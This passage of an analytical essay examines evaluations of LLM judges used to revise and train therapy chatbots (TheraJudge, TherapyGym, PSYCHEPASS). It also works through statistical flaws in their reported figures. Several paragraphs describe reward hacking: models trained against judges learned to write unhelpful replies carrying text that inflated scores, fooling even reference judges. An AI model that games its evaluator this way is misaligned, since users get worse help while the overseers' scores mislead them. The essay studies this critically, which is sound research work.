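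| Relevance | 4.68 | 4.96 | +0.28 | 15.4% | 100% |
| Safety | 4.95 | 4.98 | +0.03 | 10.1% | 100% |
| Empathy | 3.97 | 4.54 | +0.57 | 20.6% | 96.4% |
| Helpfulness | 3.89 | 4.62 | +0.73 | 14.2% | 97.4% |
| Understanding | 4.63 | 4.97 | +0.34 | 14.2% | 94.7% |
| Overall | 4.26 | 4.69 | +0.43 | 17.9% | 94.0% |

Guidance was the hardest dimension to repair. The percentages imply that 84 replies started low on it and 20 of them stayed low, compared with seven such failures across the other six dimensions combined. Yet Guidance is also where TheraJudge's ratings of whole systems agree best with those of experts. Even when the judge correctly identifies that a reply lacks next steps, an 8-billion-parameter model still has to generate good ones.

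Nearly all the improvement came from ratings that started low. These made up 17.9% of all ratings and rose by 2.45 points on average, which raises the overall average by 0.44 points, about the whole gain. Rahman and colleagues write that high-scoring replies improved too, but the higher ratings must have stayed about the same on average.

### How much of the rise is due to the judge

Low ratings tend to rise on a second rating even if nothing changes, because some of them were low by chance. If m is the average of all the ratings and r is the correlation between a clinician's first and second ratings of the same replies, a rating of x should on average become

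m + r(x − m).

The low ratings averaged about 2.2. If r were 0.6, they would rise to about 3.0 when re-rated without any revision, and that increase would account for a third of the reported 2.45-point rise. The recovery rates are therefore probably too high. However, high ratings would fall for the same reason, so re-rating alone would not normally raise the overall average.

The way the team chose cases could still have inflated the overall gain. They picked 267 of 1,000 messages for their "initially low-quality responses" but don't say who judged the quality. The table implies about 1.2 low ratings per reply, so they may have picked replies with at least one low rating. If they based the selection on the same clinician ratings that later served as the "before" scores, the average would rise on a second rating even if the replies hadn't changed.

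When a reply happens to turn out badly, a second attempt will usually be better, with or without a judge. The evaluation lacks a second reply written by Llama 3.1-8B without feedback and rated blind alongside the original and revised replies.

The ratings also come from one clinician. Significance tests on 267 replies show that the rise is unlikely to be chance variation between replies, but they don't show that another clinician would find the same rise. Two more clinicians scored only the revised replies, so their ratings can't confirm an improvement. The three clinicians' 96% agreement was on whether a reply scored at least 3, while "recovery" requires a score of at least 4.

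Even so, a clinician's ratings are a much better check than TheraJudge's own, because a clinician would have no particular reason to favor a reply that merely exploited TheraJudge's errors. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) examined a similar loop, in which one model revised essays using another's feedback. The researchers tracked the evaluator's scores through the revisions, collected human ratings on the same criteria, and defined reward hacking as a significant divergence between the two. Rahman and colleagues do not report TheraJudge's scores for the 267 replies, so readers cannot make the same comparison. If those scores rose by 0.4 points, TheraJudge remained accurate under revision, but if they rose by a full point, more than half of the apparent gain was error.

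### Which parts of TheraAgent matter

The clinician rated only the full system, while GPT-4o scored the versions with parts removed. The improvement was 0.21 points smaller without TheraJudge, 0.14 smaller without the Coach, and 0.17 smaller without both the Critic and the Coach. The Critic therefore seems to add little when the Coach is absent.

TheraJudge's contribution is harder to interpret because removing it takes away several functions at once. It shows the Coach where a reply is weak, determines when to stop and, most likely, chooses which draft to keep. Much of the 0.21 might come from keeping the best of several drafts, which would take far less compute than running a Critic and a Coach.

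GPT-4o is also poorly suited to this test because it tends to give Empathy scores close to 5, which leaves little room to measure improvement on a dimension where the clinician saw one of the largest gains. The component tests are useful for comparing designs, but they don't show that clinicians would notice the difference.

The team also found that using Llama as the writer and Qwen as the evaluator worked better than using Qwen for both. They suggest that using separate model families reduces bias in the reward, though Llama may also just be the better writer.

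### The Safety figures

The Safety results contradict each other. If 10.1% of the replies scored 3 or less, the average cannot exceed

5 − 0.101 × 2 = 4.80,

even if every other reply scored 5. The published average before revision is 4.95. The text adds that the low-scoring replies averaged 1.74 before revision and 4.93 after. With an average of 1.74, the limit falls to 4.67. A rise of 3.19 points in a tenth of the replies would also raise the overall average by about 0.32, not 0.03.

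The number of low-scoring replies is probably right. It should be 27, which is 10.1% of 267 and also the smallest number of whole-number ratings that can average both 1.74 and 4.93 after rounding (47/27 and 133/27). The error is therefore more likely in the average of 4.95. If the average after revision is correct, Safety improved by at least 0.31 points, about ten times the published gain. That would be a better result for TheraAgent, but the raw ratings are needed to confirm it.

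### Models trained against a judge

Training a model against a judge tunes its answers to that judge far more than eight rounds of revision do. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, published in March 2026, measured the effect in a controlled experiment. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference judge in place of human experts. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then used GRPO for up to 1,200 steps to train three other language models to score well with the smaller judges. Finally, the reference judge scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

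Some judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned in writing first. The table compares their agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test (Krippendorff's alpha) with what happened in training:

| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Trained models' final scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 0.897 | Low |
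| 8B, reasoning, trained with GRPO alone | 0.860 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning, then GRPO | 0.859 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning, then GRPO | 0.893 | High |

Agreement on the fixed test did not predict which judges would remain reliable when models trained against them. The 8B judge trained with GRPO alone and the 4B judge had almost identical agreement but opposite results, and models exploited the judge with the highest agreement. In every case, the models earned nearly perfect scores from the judge they trained against. Using larger judges without reasoning delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it either.

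The high scores in the last two rows were also misleading. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of these models and found that it had learned to write replies that did not help the user but contained text that raised the judge's scores. The reference judge still gave these replies high scores after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against them. GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, also overrated the model on a public creative-writing benchmark, where the model beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

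A stronger reference judge can therefore detect errors peculiar to the training judge, but not errors the two share. The successful judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, which may have given them the same blind spots. Using a judge from another company does not necessarily help. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment on school maths problems in which training raised the share of answers a judge accepted while the share of correct answers stayed flat. Judges from other model families made the same mistakes.

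TheraJudge apparently gives its scores without written reasons, like the judges in the first two rows of the table. Its agreement with experts on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that it could safely serve as the reward for training a therapy model.

### Clinicians as the final check

For *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter counselling model using a reward model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's verdicts. In tests with 100 new simulated clients, the trained model won 59.5% of comparisons against its untrained version and lost 26.0%, but it got worse at handling crises, ethics and practical suggestions. They think this is because general models tend to give direct advice and the counselling training reduced that tendency. Two counsellors had checked the judge's verdicts on 30 earlier cases, but the team reports no expert ratings of the trained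 model. The test therefore shows that the gains carry over to new simulated clients, but not whether an expert would recognize them.

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) provides that check. Its judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a detailed rubric and examples of each skill, scored complete conversations on nine CBT skills, such as agreeing an agenda and setting homework. It also flagged four kinds of safety failure, such as not responding to a crisis. The judge's skill scores had an average correlation of 0.56 with licensed practitioners' ratings of the same conversations, close to the 0.58 between practitioners. Its safety flags were 99% accurate.

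The team then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B as a therapist in conversations with simulated patients. The reward added up the skill scores and subtracted a penalty for each safety failure. Clinicians rated the model before and after training without knowing which version they were rating:

| Measure | Clinicians, before | Clinicians, after | Judge, before | Judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT skills (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
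| Rate of safety failures | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The clinicians' skill ratings rose slightly more than the judge's. If the model had mainly learned to exploit the judge, the judge's ratings would have risen more than the clinicians'. This is the best evidence in these studies that agreement can survive training, even with a moderately accurate judge. But the untrained model hardly used CBT skills, so it could improve a great deal just by doing obvious things such as assigning homework. The two sets of ratings might diverge later, when the easy improvements are used up.

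On safety, the judge and the clinicians differed slightly after training. The published rates are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests that the test covered about ten conversations, or 40 possible flags. Before training, the clinicians and the judge each flagged 15 failures. Afterwards, the clinicians flagged 8 and the judge flagged 5. The difference of three could be chance, but exploitation of the judge would also lead it to flag fewer failures than the clinicians, and its 99% accuracy on the earlier conversations did not predict the difference.

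Huang and colleagues also trained a version without the safety penalty. Its skill score still rose to 0.53, but the judge found safety failures at a rate of 0.43, slightly higher than in the untrained model. Becoming more skilled did not make the model safer. Clinicians did not rate this version, and if the judge undercounts failures in trained models, the true rate may be higher.
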